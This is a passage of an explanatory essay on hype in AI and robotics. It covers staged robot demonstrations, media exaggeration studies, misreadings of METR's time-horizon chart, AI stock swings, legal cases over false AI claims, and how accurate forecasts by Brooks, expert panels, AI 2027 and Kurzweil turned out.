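Cheaper parts could help a good deal. The parts for a Digit 5 cost about $150,000, which Agility expects to fall to $75,000 when it makes 1,000 robots a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000. Going from ten robots to 1,000 takes six to seven doublings of production, so reaching $75,000 requires costs to fall only about 10% with each doubling. Getting from there to $30,000 requires about 24% per doubling, somewhat more than the 20% Wright found for aeroplanes. If Agility could then halve the rent, a robot as fast as a person would break even working one shift, and a robot half as fast would need two shifts.

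Better software can make robots faster, and a company can send an update to its whole fleet at once, as Waymo did after the power cut. But software can't remove delays in hardware. In March 2025, Agility was preparing to release Digit 5 by the end of that year. It now plans to supply the first customers in the first half of 2027 and the rest at the end of that year.

Factories and customers also limit how quickly robot fleets can grow. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket increased by 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers a very high rate for any complex technology. Agility plans to have about 800 Digit 5s in service in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030, so its fleet would have to more than double every year. Waymo managed that from a small base, and Chinese humanoid makers may be doing so now, but that pace is hard to sustain. If 3,000 humanoids are doing useful work today, their number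 would reach a million in about eight years if it doubled every year, and in 18 years at the Falcon 9's rate.

The first large rental contracts will come up for renewal around 2030. By then, customers will know what the robots really cost and how much work they do, so the renewal rate will be better evidence than orders.

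## How companies, media and investors amplify claims

Investors value robot companies long before customers have to decide whether to renew their contracts, and often have little evidence beyond a demonstration. At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's Optimus humanoid robots mingled with guests, chatted and served drinks. Bloomberg's *Tesla Optimus Bots Were Remotely Operated at Cybercab Event* (2024) reported a few days later that remote staff had overseen many of the conversations and controlled some of the robots' actions, although the robots walked without outside control.

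Tesla did not advertise that people were remotely operating its Optimus robots at the Cybercab event, as Fortune (2025) noted, although a voice from one robot told a guest, "Today, I am assisted by a human." Elon Musk expected Optimus to become "the biggest product ever of any kind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). He has also said it could make Tesla worth $25 trillion, about 36 times the company's value at the time, which Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* put at $700 billion. Investors who hope for such a rise need to know whether the robots can serve drinks on their own or need a person to control them.

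A year later Musk posted a video of Optimus practising martial arts and wrote that it was "AI, not tele-operated". In December 2025 an Optimus at another demonstration raised its hands to its head and then fell over. To many viewers, the gesture looked like an operator taking off a headset.

### What a video can hide

The simplest trick is to keep filming a robot until it succeeds. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Viewers who see only the successful take can't tell how often the robot fails.

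Tesla's 2016 video of a self-driving car opened with a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla's director of Autopilot software had testified that the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance, that drivers took over during practice runs, and that a test car hit a fence while trying to park itself.

Sped-up videos can also hide how slowly a robot works, which affects what it costs to use. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, the robotics researcher Dipam Patel says that robots are usually very slow and that some videos run at two or four times normal speed. If Agility's $8,500-a-month robot worked at a quarter of a person's pace, it would cost about $57 for every hour of human work it replaced, even running 600 hours a month.

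A familiar setting can make a narrow skill look general. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that pouring wine from any bottle into any glass in any room is a lot harder than doing a backflip in one stage show. A robot's human shape adds to the confusion. Agility's Jonathan Hurst said that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a human dancer could, and that many start-ups prey on this to raise money. Hurst was talking about his competitors, but he is probably right about how audiences react.

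Software companies stage demonstrations as well. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with someone in real time about what he was drawing. Google had actually given the model still images and written prompts. But outsiders could soon try Gemini themselves.

A few questions help to establish what a robot video proves:

1. Did a person control or prompt the robot at any point?
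2. How many attempts did the company make, and how many failed?
3. Does the footage run at normal speed, without cuts?
4. Had the robot practised with these objects in this room?
5. Has anyone outside the company chosen the task or repeated the test?

A company could answer most of these questions with little effort. Twenty uncut successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the robot succeeds at least 86% of the time under those conditions, but not that it is ready for work. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, estimates that a robot needs at least ten years after a laboratory demonstration to reach 99.9% reliability, and another ten for each additional nine. He bases this rule on his long experience, and his slides give no data for it.

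### Exaggeration before reporters get involved

Between the laboratory and the investor, a claim passes through several groups of people who have their own reasons to simplify it.

| Step | Who gains | What often gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | Researchers who need publications and grants | Failed attempts |
| Company announcement | Firms that want customers, staff and capital | Success rates and human help |
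| News story | Outlets competing for readers, and the people they quote | Definitions and margins of error |
| Social media post | Anyone who lives on attention | Units, dates and the original source |
| Investment | Shareholders who sell before anybody tests the claim | The difference between a capability and a profit |

Some of the exaggeration starts with researchers. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts sensational words in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or about one extra word in a 200-word abstract. This was a much faster rise than outside machine learning. Machine learning also produced more important results over those years, which may justify some of the stronger language.

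The best measurements of the next two steps come from medicine, where researchers can compare a claim with a published study. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that British universities issued in 2011 and 668 news stories about the same research. It counted a claim as exaggerated if the claim went further than the journal article, for example if the article linked wine with a disease and the press release said wine causes it.

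Between 33% and 40% of the press releases exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated.

| Type of claim | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release did not | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release did not |
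|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation presented as cause | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Animal result applied to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

In the 2011 figures, about seven in ten news stories that overstated a causal claim followed a press release that had done the same. This doesn't prove that the releases caused the overstatement, because an exciting result may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. Still, the gap is very large, and it appeared again in the second study for two of the three types. Advice may be the exception because it is hard to score. For example, a press officer who adds a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate counts as exaggerating.

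Exaggeration may not win more coverage. In 2011, newspapers picked up 57% of the press releases that overstated a causal claim and 50% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Bratton and colleagues found no clear advantage either, though they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

Nobody has done an equally careful study of AI companies, and one would be harder to do because their announcements often come without a peer-reviewed article to check them against.

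### How readers misread METR's chart

Companies, media and investors can also amplify a claim when the people who first made it are careful. METR's time horizon chart shows how long people take to do software tasks that a given AI model can complete half the time. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. AI companies have competed for higher scores on it, and some people say, only half joking, that it is holding up the world's stock markets.

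MIT Technology Review called METR's time-horizon chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI". In November 2026 the magazine attributed the frequent misreadings to the measure's complexity, according to Newsroom America. One of the chart's creators had already listed many of them in a note for METR (2026). People mistake the horizon for how long a model can work alone. They apply it to every kind of work, although horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, and one Claude model's horizon for making real coffee was about two minutes. They also assume that a company can give a model any task shorter than the horizon, although some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

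The New York Times article is good. It explains that METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and it quotes critics. But it refers to tasks that an agent can complete "reliably", when METR's usual standard is a 50% success rate. It also reports that METR's second trial of programmers found a speed-up of about 20%, without mentioning that METR considered the trial's estimates unreliable.

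Newsroom America writes that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic "by a factor of two", but METR's figure covered every cause of the faster progress, not only AI. Anyone summarising a technical report might make small slips like these, but each one drops a qualification, and all three make AI look more powerful.

Social media posts sometimes show a growth curve without saying what is growing. In August 2026 Musk posted a chart with the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". Its bars grew enormously between July 2023 and July 2026, but it had no vertical axis. Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, could not tell whether the bars stood for spending, data centres or capability. An arrow labelled "it's so over" pointed to a tiny bar from around November 2024. The early part of any exponential looks tiny on an ordinary chart, so the size of that bar is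 not evidence of whether the doubts of 2024 were justified.

### What studies of AI coverage measure

News coverage of AI is less enthusiastic than its critics often suppose. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated 46% of the articles and drawbacks dominated 37%. Few articles contained grand promises, which were usually a sentence or two from someone in the industry. The tone varied greatly depending on who was quoted.

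| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The sources may not have caused the difference, because a reporter covering a product launch will call the company and one covering a scandal will call its critics. But readers can use the figures to quickly spot a story that needs a second opinion. Such stories may be common. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times's AI coverage in early 2024 worked in commercial technology.

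*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used language models to classify 12,924 articles from four regions, published between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. However, 41% of North American articles that were not mainly about AI were also negative, so American and Canadian newspapers were more negative in general, and slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects.

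None of these studies checked whether the claims were true. An article warning that AI will soon wipe out most office jobs would count as negative in them, even if it repeated a company's forecast. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found that American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers often treated AI's impact as unavoidable and only its direction as open. In the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães argues that this framing serves the interests of large technology companies even when the tone is critical.

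### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

Sociologists study the effects of such promises in a field called the sociology of expectations. They treat a promise more as an action than as a forecast. It attracts money and talent and gives suppliers and governments a reason to prepare, which makes the promised future more likely. Moore's law is the classic example. Chip makers treated it as a timetable, and from the early 1990s the American industry wrote the expected pace into a shared roadmap.

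Progress in AI depends partly on belief in the same way. Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in the compute used to train frontier models. If investors lost faith and budgets stopped growing, that compute would double every 1.7 years instead of every five months.

Competition strengthens the effect. Fisher and Severini point out that people who expect AI to transform society have a reason to develop it first. Their rivals then have a reason to hurry, whether or not they share that expectation.

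Money can't fulfil every promise, though. Hyperloop was a plan to send passengers through near-airless tubes at the speed of an airliner, and Brooks notes that all the companies formed to commercialise it have shut down. Chip makers in the 1990s, by contrast, already knew roughly how to build the next generation of chips and had customers waiting. A promise probably has its best chance when the main obstacle is a lack of money or coordination, which is much more true of building data centres than of giving robots a sense of touch.

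### Testing the hype cycle

Since 1995, the consulting firm Gartner has offered a popular account of how expectations of new technologies change. In its hype cycle, a technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gradually to a "plateau of productivity". The vertical axis has no unit, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the curve.

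AI doesn't fit the hype cycle well. In the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied, the number of articles about AI rose from 2016, peaked in 2019, fell for a few years and then surged in 2023. Brooks lists six waves of excitement about neural networks since 1943, four about self-driving cars and two about humanoid robots.

Few other technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle either. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Mullany, 2016) found that more than 50 technologies appeared on Gartner's charts for only one year, while only a handful moved through the cycle roughly as drawn. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies complete the cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the "trough of disillusionment" never recover. Disappointment is therefore a poor reason to expect a recovery. It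 is also a poor reason to expect failure, since many technologies come into wide use without going through the cycle.

### What share prices reveal

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

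Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) described investors as worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. These worries were not about what the models can do. On the day of the 5.5% fall, METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI released its solutions to two famous problems in optimization.

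A standard formula shows how little news it takes to move a share price:

price = D / (r − g)

Here D is next year's payment to shareholders, r is the yearly return they demand, and g is the rate at which they expect the payments to grow. If r is 9% and g is 5%, the share is worth 25 times D. If investors lower g to 4%, the share is worth 20 times D, so its price falls by a fifth even if the technology has not changed. Higher growth expectations can raise the price in the same way, so the boom before the fall was no better as evidence of technical progress.

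### False claims and the law

US authorities punish some false claims about AI. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they didn't. That September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced five cases, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising 98% accuracy for a detector of AI-written text that scored 53% in tests.

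Albert Saniger raised more than $42 million for his shopping app, Nate. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged him with fraud. They alleged that Nate had told investors AI was completing customers' purchases, when the true automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines were making the purchases by hand.

These cases all concern what a product could already do, which investigators can check. The same goes for faked demonstrations. In 2022 a jury convicted Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola, of fraud, in a trial that featured a promotional video of a truck that was really rolling down a hill. (President Trump pardoned Milton in 2025.)

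Executives have a good reason to talk about the future, because forecasts are legally much safer than claims about what a product has already done. A 1995 law shields listed companies from many private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, provided they attach meaningful warnings. A company that is far too optimistic about next year usually won't end up in court, though it may if it lies about what its robot did last week.

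### Dismissal also spreads and pays

Sceptics also amplify claims. Programmers in METR's first trial took 19% longer with AI, and The Star reports that sceptics seized on this as proof that the coding revolution was mostly hype. The result applied only to the tools of early 2025, so quoting it a year later as a fact about AI in general is the same mistake as treating the time horizon as a forecast about jobs.

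In January 2026 the researcher Nathan Witkin wrote that METR's evaluation was "a hair's breadth from being totally useless". That was far too harsh, because the doubling time changed little in the November reanalysis. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the more useful complaint that even experts readily accept flawed research if it looks rigorous and supports what they already believe. Sceptics are no less likely to do this.

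Strong titles attract readers on both sides of the debate. Naam called an article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, although it opens by calling AI's real abilities impressive. People can also earn a living from correcting hype as well as from spreading it. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, keeps most of an analysis of myths about METR's chart for paying subscribers.

News coverage can also miss progress. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles from three newspapers, published up to June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, disappointment was a more common theme than grand promises, and only five raised the fear of mass job losses. According to thegeek.games' *Media Hype and Media Backlash Shape AI’s Future*, Vicsek has since said that generative AI was already advanced well before 2022 but got little press attention.

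### Whether hype counts against a technology

Brooks complains that extraordinary hype is far more common than extraordinary technology. He is surely right, but a hyped technology can still be more likely to succeed than an average one. If 10 of every 100 new technologies turn out to be extraordinary, and people hype those 10 and 30 others, three-quarters of the hyped technologies will disappoint. But a hyped technology will still have a 25% chance of being extraordinary, compared with 10% for a new technology picked at random. Hype would be evidence against a technology only if worthless technologies were more likely to be hyped than valuable ones.

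The internet is one example. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq fell by 78% and many of the companies behind the boom turned out to be worthless, but internet use kept growing every year.

An exaggerated claim counts against the person who made it. Tesla's use of hidden operators is a good reason to distrust its next demonstration, but it has no bearing on a laboratory that publishes its failure rates, let alone on language models. If an executive would predict a revolution whether or not one was coming, the prediction is best ignored, because it is not evidence for or against one.

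If a company releases one polished robot video after another but never gives a success rate, the rate is probably unimpressive. A company whose robot succeeds 99% of the time has good reason to publish the figure, since it would impress customers and investors. Companies can fairly say that they keep training methods secret to protect them from rivals, but a success rate would hardly help a rival build a better robot.

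## Whose forecasts came true

A forecast with a date is easier to check than a robot video, because anyone can see whether it came true by then. Enough forecasts about AI, cars and robots have now passed their dates to compare how accurate the forecasters were.

### Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his notation, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by 2028, and "NIML" (not in my lifetime) means not before 2050, when he will be 95.

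In January 2026, Brooks found that his 2018 predictions had held up well, though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. In July, he settled seven more ahead of time and left 19 open (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

| Prediction | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with restrictions | NET 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
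| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Less than 8.5% in 2025 |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | NET 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
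| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | NET 2022, BY 2026 | Both companies have paused their flights |

Of the 53 dates in Brooks's tables, 42 are "no earlier than" (NET) or "not in my lifetime" (NIML), so only faster progress than he predicted can make them wrong. He calls his prediction about electric cars "solid", although he also thinks its date of 2027 was probably wildly optimistic. Someone who had written NET 2040 beside everything would have an even better record but would have told readers less.

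A NET date is informative when other people expect the event sooner, and in 2018 many did. Brooks lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. However, Brooks (2022) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he chose his subjects because he saw "an immense amount of hype" about them. A sceptic who picks the most hyped technologies will probably do better than one who has to predict everything.

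He also grades his own predictions. In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where a technology seems to have arrived early but isn't what its makers promised. He puts Waymo's San Francisco service there because people still help the cars remotely, and he says he wants to count such predictions as accurate.

Brooks is right that companies had promised cars that needed no human help. But in July he relaxed that requirement to count services like Waymo's when judging another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 big US cities before 2028. This was fair, since it made his own prediction easier to disprove. He will probably still be right, because Waymo would have to expand from 14 cities to 50 by the end of 2027. But if he applied the relaxed requirement throughout, his "no earlier than 2032" prediction would be wrong by more than seven years and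 his "no earlier than 2021" prediction by less than three months.

Even an honest scorecard covers only the opinions its author chose to write down, so some of Brooks's biggest surprises don't affect his score. He did not foresee that Falcon 9 launches would grow by 38% a year, for example, but he had made no prediction about them. He also nearly included a prediction of when Bitcoin, then at about $13,000, would fall to $200, but sensibly left it out because he knew too little about the subject.

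### Brooks on software

Brooks has a good record on machines that move and a much weaker one on AI software. He gets credit for predicting that something new would dominate AI between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers would already have published papers on it. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper behind today's language models, had appeared in June 2017. But Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models, and even in January 2023 he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. His prediction also asked for something beyond deep learning. Language models are still deep neural networks, only much larger, so a strict scorer could call the prediction wrong.

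In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, Brooks made new predictions that are not counted in his 2018 tables. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quotes him as writing that large language models "may find a niche" and that their novelty would wear off. He thought people were wrong to take ChatGPT as a sign that everything had changed. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion weekly users, far more than a niche product would have. He also wrote that such models are not the foundation for generally intelligent systems, and he may still be right about that.

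He sometimes scores himself too harshly. In 2018 he predicted that by 2025 companies would have deployed a conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns. In January 2026 he marked this as too optimistic, on the grounds that language models lack a proper memory of past events. But ChatGPT had been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since April 2025, so another scorer might have judged the prediction at least partly correct.

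### The forecasting panel

Recent forecasts about AI software have mostly underestimated how fast it would improve. The best evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute. It regularly asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) for predictions with numbers and dates. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and reviewed its forecasts, along with his own, in October 2026.

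| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May 2026 |
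| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The programming result, which looks like the worst miss, rests on very few problems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, the score the median expert had expected five years later. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each and three between them. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. The experts were clearly too cautious, but solving two more problems by luck would have raised the score by 13 points.

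According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best model had an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original figure. The 4.3-month doubling time in METR's January 2026 update would have given 5.8 hours. METR's November results suggest roughly seven.

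The median expert in effect used the old trend after evidence for a faster one was available. Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. But his formal forecast for the 80% horizon, six hours by the end of 2026, was much better than the median expert's.

Splitting the difference was a reasonable choice at the time. If progress had slowed, Todd's numbers would have been more accurate than those of people who trusted the new trend. Many of the questions depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so a group that got that wrong would miss most of them. Five misses are therefore weaker evidence of poor judgment than they seem.

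Forecasters can also overcorrect. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. A month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that this forecast already felt much too conservative, and raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, or a working week, which is well above her first median but less than half of her revised guess.

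### A group that got 2025 mostly right

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey by the website AI Digest, which collected forecasts from 421 people, mostly followers of the site. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

This group did well on AI benchmarks. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. It was almost exactly right on a set of machine-learning research problems, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on a test of using a computer and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. The panel answered different questions from this group, and at different times, so their results can't be compared directly. Still, Todd's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than this group's forecast for the end of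 2025.

Even these enthusiasts badly underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when a better one was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from that level, whereas many of them assumed it would grow two- to threefold a year, which would have brought their forecast to at most $19.2 billion even with the better starting figure.

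The forecasters overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Todd says he and most of the panel correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. That forecast was cautious, but some technology leaders had expected much larger effects.

### Thirty years early in mathematics

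AI researchers made the largest error. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences were asked when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. The median answer was about 2054, almost 30 years away. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven, on the Navier-Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey.

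The panel did better, though its record here depends on how one scores it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts experts who put the chance at 81% with others who put it at 30%.

A standard way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The median expert's 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, which is respectable for an event that came 14 years before the deadline. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores 0.86. These scores don't show that the experts had a better idea of the date, because the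 experts were answering an easier question. The panel also gave chances for 2027 and 2030, which will be a much better test.

Todd thinks he went wrong by expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the result. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast, made in July 2025, "pure fantasy".

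Marcus has had successes too. He predicted that by the end of 2025, no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions*, which scores forecasts by many people, marks this one as correct.

### Company leaders and the wording of a promise

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code.

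Four sources have since assessed the forecast, and they disagree. *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "false in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is not a good measure of programming. The AI Forecast Ledger (2026), an unsigned website, counts it as a miss. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) had saved the quotation for a year, expecting it to look laughable, but concluded that although Amodei was not exactly right, 90% of lines might well be true. Amodei later said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* notes that he had an incentive to say so, but also that people often misquote him by leaving out the "may".

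Amodei did not say whose code he meant, or whether a line counts as AI-written if a person requested, checked and changed it. The forecast could therefore be true at Anthropic and false at most other companies at the same time. If he meant programmers worldwide, September 2025 was too early, but the forecast was still much closer to the truth than the idea that AI would never do most of the typing.

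Company leaders are hard to rate as a group because the forecasts that get tracked are not a representative sample. The Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and rated only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The incorrect ones included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the website tracks the "loudest" predictions, and extreme predictions tend to attract a lot of attention. Five forecasts are also too few to establish a success rate.

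Todd judges the forecasts less harshly. He says that in the past 18 months mostly only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. In his view, a reader who took "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That rule is useful for AI software in this period but would have failed badly for self-driving cars. Some of the executives' dates on Brooks's list had passed seven years earlier, and the cars they described still did not exist.

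A larger forecast, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that this would require AI able to do virtually all AI research without people. This autumn METR thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to do that. If that doesn't change within a few months, Anthropic's forecast will also have been too early.

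### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues made their forecasts unusually easy to check by describing month by month how AI might advance to superintelligence. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later. They have since measured how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. If something the scenario places 20 months after publication takes 25 months, the pace is 80%.

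Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated overall progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. The overall estimate depended heavily on the method of averaging, ranging from 58% to 66% when averaged over categories of predictions and from 75% to 84% over individual predictions.

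In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise reflects faster progress, but they had also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmarks on which the scenario had done poorly, so the two figures don't show how much reality caught up with the scenario. According to Todd, the largest company was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had expected for September 2026. But China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and the scenario's biggest numerical error was on the public salience of AI. Both *AI 2027* and the AI Digest forecasters seem to have assumed that other people would soon worry about AI as much as they did.

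The team graded its own predictions, but it published them with the results in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can redo the calculations. It has moved its dates in both directions. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had brought their medians forward by about a year and a half because of faster progress in programming (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of the scenario.

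Progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace over 16 months is impressive for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction. But those months cover the easier part of the scenario, in which existing trends mostly continue. It is too early to test the claim that automated research will lead to superintelligence within about a year.

### Why people disagree about Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil has scored his own forecasts much higher than outside volunteers have. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019 and 2029. He later reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge 172 statements from the book about 2009, and they rated fewer than half as true or mostly true. In a later exercise, volunteers judged more than half of the statements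 about 2019 to be plainly false.

Kurzweil counted a prediction as essentially correct if it was on course to come true a year or two late, while the volunteers judged whether it was true on the date he gave. The scorers also had to decide whether a technology only had to exist or people had to be using it. For example, Kurzweil wrote that in 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated their conversations. Engineers had built such systems by then, but few people used them. Many of his predictions were about how widely people would use a technology, so his score depends heavily on how much weight one gives to words like "commonly".

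Some of Kurzweil's numerical forecasts are easier to judge. He expected $1,000 to buy 20,000 trillion calculations a second by 2019, which was his estimate for the human brain. A graphics card at about that price could do some 13 trillion standard calculations a second, roughly 1,500 times fewer. He had built his case on the growth of computing power per dollar, and he overestimated it.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is doing much better. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Many researchers thought this absurdly early. By January 2023 even Brooks wrote that ChatGPT and similar systems went well beyond such comparisons. Kurzweil was too optimistic about how much hardware AI would have and how soon people would adopt new devices, but he was about right on when machines would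 learn to converse.

### Results by domain

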